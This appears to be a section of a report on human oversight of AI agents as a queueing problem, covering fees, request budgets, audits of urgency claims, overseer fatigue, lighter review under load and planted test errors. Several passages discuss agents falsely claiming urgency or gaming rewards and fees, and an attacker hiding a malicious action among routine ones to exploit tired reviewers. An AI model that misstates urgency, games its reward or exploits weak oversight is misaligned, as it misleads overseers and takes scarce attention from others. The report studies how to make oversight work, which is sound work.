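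In a simulation, four robots each had to cross eight stretches of a city. Attempts and failures counted as negative rewards. The average reward was −132 with bidding and −200 with the index rule of Dahiya and colleagues, which assumes that the operator's skill is known. Each robot had two minutes to compute each bid, half as long as an overseer in the running example takes to answer. Costen and colleagues note that better code would be much faster, and that their method performed better even with less time.

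The experiment shows the value of learning about the operator, but it doesn't test whether robots bid honestly, because they cooperate and winners pay nothing. A robot whose owner competes with the others' owners could double its bids and win more help for free. In a second-price auction the winner pays the highest losing bid, so in a single round no robot gains by misstating what help is worth to it. Over many rounds, a robot may gain by bidding low until the competition is weaker.

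### Would a fee change what an agent does?

An agent has no money of its own, so a fee changes its behaviour only if its training or its owner's budget makes the fee matter. Trinh and colleagues' deduction of 0.1 acted as a fee on useless questions, and the trained model asked fewer of them. This result supports including fees in a training reward.

A fee that appears only in an agent's instructions is a request to ask for help sparingly, so its effect depends on how well the model follows instructions. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that a model that has learned to pursue what its grader rewards might ignore a fee the grader never counted, although their experiments didn't test this. The designer can test whether the fee has an effect by changing it for a random half of the agents and comparing how often each half asks for help.

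If the owner pays the fee, they may rewrite the agents' instructions to cut the bill. This incentive is useful if the owner would also be harmed by the agents' mistakes. If the mistakes would harm other people, the fee discourages requests that protect them, so the pool should charge only for priority, not for the request itself.

### Budgets and audits

A request budget limits agents' requests without requiring payments. Li and colleagues, for example, allowed each agent five questions per task. Limiting only urgent labels is safer than limiting all requests, because an agent that has used up its urgent labels can still ask and wait its turn. Requests required by company policy or law should never count against a limit.

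Urgent problems don't arrive evenly. In the running example, each agent has an average of two urgent requests in an eight-hour shift. If every agent gets two urgent labels, about a third of them will have more than two urgent requests, and 27% of all urgent requests will go without a label. Other agents will have labels left over and may use them on ordinary requests. If the whole fleet shares 80 labels instead, less than 5% of urgent requests will go without one, but each agent will have a reason to use the labels before the others do.

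Audits handle uneven days better because they don't limit how many honest claims an agent can make. If someone later checks one urgent claim in ten, and a false claim saves 10.9 minutes, the penalty must be worth more than 109 minutes to deter lying. An agent could lose the urgent label for its next three urgent requests, a loss worth about 164 minutes at the rates above. That penalty won't deter an agent that never has urgent requests, and like a fee, it works only if the loss affects the agent's training or its owner. The penalty would also have to be seven times as large if almost everyone were already lying, so audits should begin while most labels are still honest.

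Checking one claim in ten means about one audit an hour. If each audit takes 4 minutes and joins the ordinary line, the average wait rises from 9.6 to 12.6 minutes, so auditors should work in quiet periods or come from outside the pool. They should also judge a claim by the information the agent had when it asked. A warning about a payment may have been urgent at the time, even if the payment later turned out to be harmless.

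Unlike an audit, a budget works even when nobody can reliably tell afterwards which claims were true. A system can combine the two by letting agents exceed their budget and auditing every claim beyond it.

### When more autonomy does no harm

Fees and audits of urgency don't make an agent ask when it should. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model the decision to ask as a game between one agent and one person. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust or check. The person can correct the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the person checks. Otherwise, the agent's planned action goes ahead.

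Overman and Bayati prove that an agent that gains by acting instead of asking can't make the person worse off if two conditions hold. The first is that the game has a potential, a single function that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever only that player changes its behaviour. The person's payoff then equals the potential plus a remainder that depends only on the agent's behaviour. The second condition is that this remainder doesn't fall when the agent acts instead of asking, which rules out a person who benefits simply from being asked. If the agent gains by acting, the potential rises by the same amount and the remainder doesn't fall, so the person's payoff can't fall.

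The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the person the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for each request and each check. Overman and Bayati trained language models in both roles on 114 scenarios with vague instructions, such as a first cryptocurrency trade with no amount given. On 30 new scenarios, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. This shows that a shared reward can teach an agent to ask selectively when the training reward already reflects which steps are dangerous. However, the "person" was also a model, and it never had other agents waiting for help.

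The guarantee weakens quickly if the two rewards differ. If each player's reward can depart from a shared one by up to κ per step, the person may lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent acts for its own gain, where γ is the weight of the next step relative to the current one. With γ at 0.99, the limit is 400κ. In Overman and Bayati's example of a robot crossing a grid with lava, one step into the lava carries a penalty of 50. If κ is 0.125, the limit is also 50, so the formula cannot rule out a loss that large. The conditions are best used as a specification for the agent's reward, because an existing agent may not meet them.

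The theorem also doesn't cover agents that ask too much. In the model, each request carries a fixed penalty, whereas in a shared pool the burden of a request depends on how many others are asking. Overman and Bayati suggest extending the approach to many agents but haven't yet worked out the guarantees.

### One owner or several

When all the agents belong to one owner, false urgency is an accident of training or instructions, and the owner can correct it without payments. The owner can stop asking agents how urgent a request is and have the queue program calculate it from facts the agents can't change, such as the deadline, the value of the order or the number of other agents held up. An owner who rents a model and can't retrain it can still set these rules. Bids like those of Costen and colleagues also suit this case, provided that every robot computes its bid with the same accurate formula.

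When several companies rent the same pool of overseers, each gains if its own agents go first, and can instruct them to claim priority. Fees in real money are then more likely to work, because the companies pay them, but they also let a rich company's trivial request overtake a poor company's urgent one. Budgets should apply to each owner, not each agent, or an owner could get more urgent labels by running more agents. The audits should be independent, because the companies are competitors and the firm that sells the pool's time may profit from priority. Anyone with access could also raise the load on purpose, so the pool needs a limit on how much of its time each owner can use.

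## When overseers slow down or check less under load

The calculations so far assume that an overseer takes 4 minutes on average to answer a request and is equally accurate however long the line is. People may slow down after hours without a break, or hurry when they see a backlog. Hurrying shortens the line, so a manager who looks only at waiting times will see an improvement even if the answers become less accurate.

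### Overseers who need rest

Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, modelled an operator whose speed depends on how busy they have recently been. The operator's state, x, lies between 0 and 1. It drifts towards 1 during work and towards 0 during rest:

dx/dt = (b − x)/τ

Here b is 1 when the operator is busy and 0 when idle, and τ sets how long past work matters. A task that the operator starts in state x takes time S(x). S may be U-shaped, so that both bored and exhausted operators are slow.

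A controller holds back the next task until x has fallen to a threshold. Unlike an admission rule, it never discards a task. Savla and Frazzoli prove that with the right threshold, the queue stays finite at the highest arrival rate that any release rule could handle. If S(x) doesn't rise steeply enough near x = 1, holding tasks back doesn't help.

Suppose that in the running example an answer takes 4 minutes if the overseer has been busy at most 70% of the time, rising steadily to 7 minutes if the overseer never stops. If x changes slowly compared with the length of an answer, it roughly equals the overseer's recent utilisation. An overseer who works without a break answers 60/7 = 8.6 requests an hour, while one who rests 30% of the time answers 0.7 × 60/4 = 10.5. Resting 30% of the time raises output only if constant work would make answers at least 43% slower.

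With this curve, three overseers can answer at most 31.5 requests an hour, not 45, so the pool needs a fourth. Four overseers can handle 40 requests an hour at 67% utilisation. But if a long surge keeps them all busy until each answer takes 7 minutes, they complete only 34 an hour, and the backlog keeps growing after the surge ends. An M/M/c pool with enough capacity always recovers, but here someone has to make the overseers rest, after which they complete 42 an hour and slowly catch up.

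These figures only illustrate the mechanism. Savla and Frazzoli assume a single operator and tasks that arrive at regular intervals. They took the U-shape from the Yerkes–Dodson law, a rule about arousal and performance that goes back to a 1908 experiment on mice. Their later paper, *Dynamical Queue-based Task Management Policies for Human Operators*, calls the experimental support "loose". *A Dynamical Queue Approach to Intelligent Task Management for Human Operators* (2012) offers "preliminary empirical evidence".

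### Is there a ceiling near 70%?

The 70% in that example recurs in research on human operators. *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control Task*, by Lee, Kolling and Lewis, cites three earlier studies. Cummings and Guerlain found in 2007 that people redirecting cruise missiles did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. A 2010 study of people supervising several drones found a similar effect. In 1978, Schmidt found that delays in air traffic controllers' tasks grew rapidly as utilisation rose from 65% to 75%. Schmidt's result is weak evidence about people, though, because it came from a queueing model, and delays rise steeply with utilisation even if the server never tires.

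Lee and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 28 students with no experience of air traffic control set the speeds of simulated aircraft to prevent collisions. The students worked in spells separated by breaks of 8 to 30 seconds, and each cycle of break and work ended at 90% utilisation. The share of wrong or late decisions rose by about 1.4 percentage points for every 10 points of utilisation, with no sudden jump. The fitted line gives 33% at 70% utilisation and 36% at 89%.

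The effect did not build up from one cycle to the next, which suggests that even short breaks help. But within each cycle, utilisation rose with the time since the last break, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The sessions also lasted no more than 20 minutes, so they provide little evidence about how people perform seven hours into a shift.

European air traffic control uses a formal workload limit of 70%. In *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology*, Russo explains that a sector of airspace reaches capacity when a controller's recorded tasks take 42 minutes in an hour. The other 18 minutes are for recuperation and for work that the method can't count as separate events, such as watching the radar screen. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic agency, set the 70% limit by adjusting its model during early studies that also used real-time simulations.

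The US Federal Aviation Administration uses a limit of 90%. At a workshop recorded in ICAO's *Airspace Capacity* (2025), Vern Payne answered questions about the agency's method and said that automation relieves American controllers of other duties, leaving them more time to keep aircraft apart. The two limits may therefore differ mainly in which tasks are counted as work. The American figures also rest on incomplete evidence. In *Air Traffic Controller Staffing in the En Route Domain*, a Transportation Research Board committee reviewed the agency's model for estimating controllers' task time and asked for more data to validate many key assumptions.

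A designer can reasonably start from 70% utilization, but this is not a measured limit of human attention. If a log of overseers' work leaves out messages, note-taking and reading about unfamiliar projects, overseers who appear 70% busy may have no spare time.

### Careful answers and quick ones

Overseers can also respond to a long line by doing each job less thoroughly. In *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues*, Gupta and Srivastava (2022) modeled an operator who can handle each task carefully or quickly, skip it, or rest. Careful work earns a higher reward but takes longer and tires the operator more. The operator loses a fixed amount of reward per unit of time for each task in the line.

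In Gupta and Srivastava's numerical example, an operator in good condition should work carefully when the line is short and quickly when it is longer. A tired operator should rest if the line is fairly short and skip tasks if it is long, because every task waits while a tired person works slowly. They prove that, for each level of tiredness, the best action changes in a fixed order as the line grows: careful work, quick work, rest (if the operator is tired), then skipping. The proof requires a line that is almost never empty and actions that differ enough in how long they take. Without those conditions, the best action can switch from skipping to quick work and back to skipping as the line grows slightly, and an operator would find such advice hard to trust.

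When an overseer skips a request, the agent gets no answer and the default for unanswered requests takes effect. Gupta and Srivastava write that a designer should ideally control the arrival rate so that skipping is never the best choice. Their method also requires a measure of the operator's mental state at every moment, perhaps from brain signals or eye tracking, and they have not tested it on people. A simpler system could instead use the time since the overseer's last break.

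### Why a busy reviewer checks less

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show that checking less can be a rational response to a long line. In their model, a person reviews drafts written by an AI system. A draft contains an error with probability π, and the chance that an error remains after a review of length r is πe^(−κr), where κ measures the reviewer's skill. An error that gets through causes a loss K, and each unit of review time adds a loss θ because other tasks have to wait.

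At the start of a review, extra time reduces the expected loss at a rate of κKπ. The reviewer should therefore begin only if this exceeds θ, or equivalently if

π > θ/(κK)

Above this cutoff, the best review time is (1/κ) × ln(κKπ/θ). A higher θ raises the cutoff and shortens every review that still takes place.

In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, the number of drafts stays the same but more of them look risky. This gives the reviewer more to check, so θ triples and the cutoff below which drafts get no review rises from 11% to 33%. A draft with a 20% chance of error would get about 19 minutes of review before the change and none after. As risky drafts become more common, the reviewer lets riskier ones through unchecked.

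A controller makes the same trade-off when it raises its admission threshold as the backlog grows. But the controller's threshold is written down, and a designer can exempt from it the actions that a person must review. A reviewer's private cutoff doesn't appear in the log, which records only that someone reviewed and approved the request. The reviewer may also use a lower K than the organisation would, particularly if the manager praises fast answers.

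*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners whose promotion reduced the hours they had for each application. They then searched less and granted more patents, which were less valid on average. This is good evidence from real decisions that less time leads to more lenient review, although the examiners' time was cut permanently rather than by a queue that grew over an afternoon.

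### Short waits can be a bad sign

If the three overseers in the running example cut their average answer time from 4 minutes to 3, the average wait falls from 9.6 minutes to 1.3. Adding a fourth overseer while answers still take 4 minutes would reduce it to 1.1, so it would be hard to tell from a dashboard of waiting times whether the overseers were hurrying or another had been hired.

Suppose 4 minutes of review catches 90% of dangerous requests. Under Bartolucci and Vivo's formula, 3 minutes catches 82%. If one request in 20 is dangerous, the overseers miss 2.8 dangerous requests in an eight-hour shift instead of 1.6. A manager who uses the logged 3 minutes to calculate staffing will conclude that three overseers are enough, and hurried reviews will become standard.

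One simple check is to compare how long overseers take to answer the same kind of request when nobody is waiting and when the line is long. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest two similar warning signs: reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or review times don't increase when the agents' work becomes more complex. These checks would not have caught the errors of the pilots Chu and Rouse describe, because the pilots' pace hardly changed under load.

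Approval rates are even less informative. Suppose 5% of requests are bad and overseers never reject a good one. If they catch 90% of the bad requests, they approve 95.5% of all requests. If they catch only half, they approve 97.5%. Five times as many bad requests get through, but the approval rate rises by only two percentage points. A high approval rate in a coding agent could mean that the agent rarely proposes anything bad, or that its user has stopped reading the requests.

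### When AI drafts lengthen the line

Bartolucci and Vivo show that giving overseers an AI system to draft their answers can reduce the average handling time and still make requests wait longer. In their example, a task takes a person an hour without help. With an AI draft, the person spends half an hour on review, but 15% of drafts contain an error that gets through and later takes an average of 2.3 hours to repair. The average handling time falls to 0.85 hours, but the variance rises sharply, and by the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula a higher variance means a longer wait.

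AI drafts raise the average wait from 33 minutes to 42 if people would be busy half the time without AI. If people would be busy 90% of the time, drafts cut the wait from 5.0 hours to 3.1, because the time saved matters more in a crowded system. Drafts leave the average wait unchanged if people would be busy about 76% of the time.

This example hardly supports the claim in the paper's title that faster tasks "slow down the workflow". At a load of 50%, the wait plus the handling time is 1.55 hours without AI and 1.56 with it, and the total does not rise by much more than 1% at any load. With AI, people wait longer for the work to begin, but it then takes less time. The example could also understate the harm, because the model counts a repair as part of the original job, whereas a real repair arrives later and may interrupt something else.

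Drafts can relieve an overloaded pool only if reviewing and repairing them takes less time on average than answering without them. Suppose two overseers receive 40 requests an hour, which need 160 minutes of work when only 120 are available. If drafts reduce the average time per request from 4 minutes to 2.5, the overseers must use them for more than two-thirds of requests to stop the queue from growing. The designer should include repairs when measuring the 2.5 minutes, because timing only the first review would understate the work.

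### Can more requests make agents less safe?

The more often an agent asks for help, the more of its overseer's attention it takes up. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how this could backfire, using 125 actions by a coding agent, chosen to include many hard cases. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. A language model scored most of the actions for risk, simple rules scored the clear cases, and every action that scored above a cutoff went to a simulated reviewer.

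The reviewer makes no mistakes in the first C reviews. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by 2 percentage points with each review, until it reaches 20%. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that got through, either because the agent never asked or because the reviewer missed them.

| Reviews before fatigue starts (C) | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when the agent escalates everything |
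|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, escalating every action let about 47 of the 83 dangerous ones through, compared with 35 at the best escalation rate. An attacker could exploit such fatigue by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. With 50 routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time if the system escalated 88% of routine actions, and never if it escalated 26%.

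These results follow from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed and did not fit to data from any person, as the paper acknowledges. The curve also doesn't include recovery, and one reviewer handles up to 125 requests in a row without a break. If five fresh reviewers took 25 requests each, under the same formula they would catch every dangerous action, and escalating everything would be the safest policy. The simulation is therefore better evidence for limiting how many requests each person reviews than for making agents ask less.

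The safety labels are uncertain too. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and their agreement was only moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the "cautious" one called 45 safe. The amount of danger the simulation counts as missed therefore depends partly on who judges the actions.

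### Evidence from real work

There is little direct evidence on how people who approve agents' actions perform under load. Turan knows of no measured fatigue curve for this kind of work and writes that a study of real reviewers would produce the first. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents wears down the skills that oversight needs, and describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. But this is a position paper, and much of its support comes from users' own accounts and from research on other kinds of automation.

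Records that companies already keep could give a rough idea of whether overload makes reviewers miss more errors. Suppose a software firm's developers start using AI and submit twice as many pull requests (proposed code changes), but the share later reverted stays the same. That would be a hopeful sign, because the share would probably rise if overload made reviewers miss errors on anything like the scale of Turan's simulation.

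The share of changes reverted is an incomplete measure, however. If the number of changes doubles and the same share is reverted, the number of reverts also doubles. Reverts also record only faults that someone noticed and chose to undo, and developers often repair a fault with a further change instead. Naito points out that institutions respond to the errors they detect, while undetected errors grow with volume. The share reverted would also stay the same if changes were faulty twice as often but people noticed half as large a share of the faults. A firm that orders more pull requests may also get smaller ones, which are easier to review.

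Even so, such records would come from real work, whereas the pessimistic results come from models that assume their fatigue curves and repair times. A steady share would be evidence against a collapse in review quality at that firm. It couldn't rule out a smaller decline, and a designer couldn't use it to predict what would happen to three people who approve payments at 89% utilisation.

### Testing overseers with planted errors

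A designer can measure accuracy under load directly by planting errors. Mitchell and colleagues call these canaries, and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a move to other work or retraining. For a pool of overseers, the software could copy a real purchase request, raise the price above the permitted limit and add it to the line like any other. The software must block the purchase even if the overseer approves it. The log should record the overseer's answer, the length of the line, how busy the overseer was in the previous hour and the time since their last break.

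The test needs a lot of data. If overseers catch 45 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. Reliably telling a 90% catch rate in quiet hours from an 80% rate in busy hours takes about 200 planted errors in quiet hours and 200 in busy ones. At two an hour, that takes 25 eight-hour shifts, or more if busy hours are rare.

Tests also add to the load. Two more requests an hour would raise the average wait from 9.6 to 17.5 minutes with three overseers, but only from 1.1 to 1.4 with four. In the smaller pool, the extra load could cause the errors the tests are meant to detect.

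Reviewers tend to check less when errors are rare, as Naito notes, and to miss a larger share of them. If a test plants errors in one of every twenty requests when real errors occur in one of every thousand, overseers will be more alert than usual, and the test will overestimate how many errors they normally catch. Planting errors at a lower rate over a longer period is better. The designer should also have someone recheck a sample of rejections, because an overseer who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

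Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people try to score well on it. Overseers who fear for their jobs may learn to recognise the tests. A manager who wants to know how much work the pool can handle needs only the combined results at each level of load, not a ranking of individuals.

### Setting a workload cap

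A cap of 70% allows each overseer 42 minutes of recorded work an hour, or 10.5 answers of 4 minutes each. Forty requests an hour then require four overseers, the same number needed to keep the average wait short. For 400 agents, square-root staffing gives 31 overseers, who would be busy 86% of the time, while the cap requires 39. In a large pool, waits stay short even when overseers have too little time to rest, so the number of overseers needed will usually depend on the cap.

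Waits also depend on how strictly the software enforces the cap. If each overseer had to rest for 1.7 minutes after every 4-minute answer, the average wait with four overseers would rise from 1.1 minutes to about 27, while with five it would be 2.3 minutes. A limit on each overseer's average over several hours is less disruptive, because overseers can then handle short bursts without forced rests. Even a limit on the hourly total would delay requests fairly often in the pool of four, because more than 42 requests arrive by chance in about a third of hours.

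The designer also has to decide what happens to requests that arrive when everyone has reached the cap. Low-risk ones can wait, or the agents can handle them alone. For the rest, the manager should call in reserves or leave the actions undone. Without such a plan, overseers will probably hurry to keep up and exceed the cap.

The manager can then plant errors to test whether the 70% cap is right for this pool. If overseers catch as many errors at 80% as at 60%, the manager can raise the cap. If accuracy already falls at 60%, the manager should lower it, or first try longer breaks and a mix of tasks. The manager should also check the quietest hours, because an overseer who gets one request in an afternoon may be slow and inattentive when it comes.
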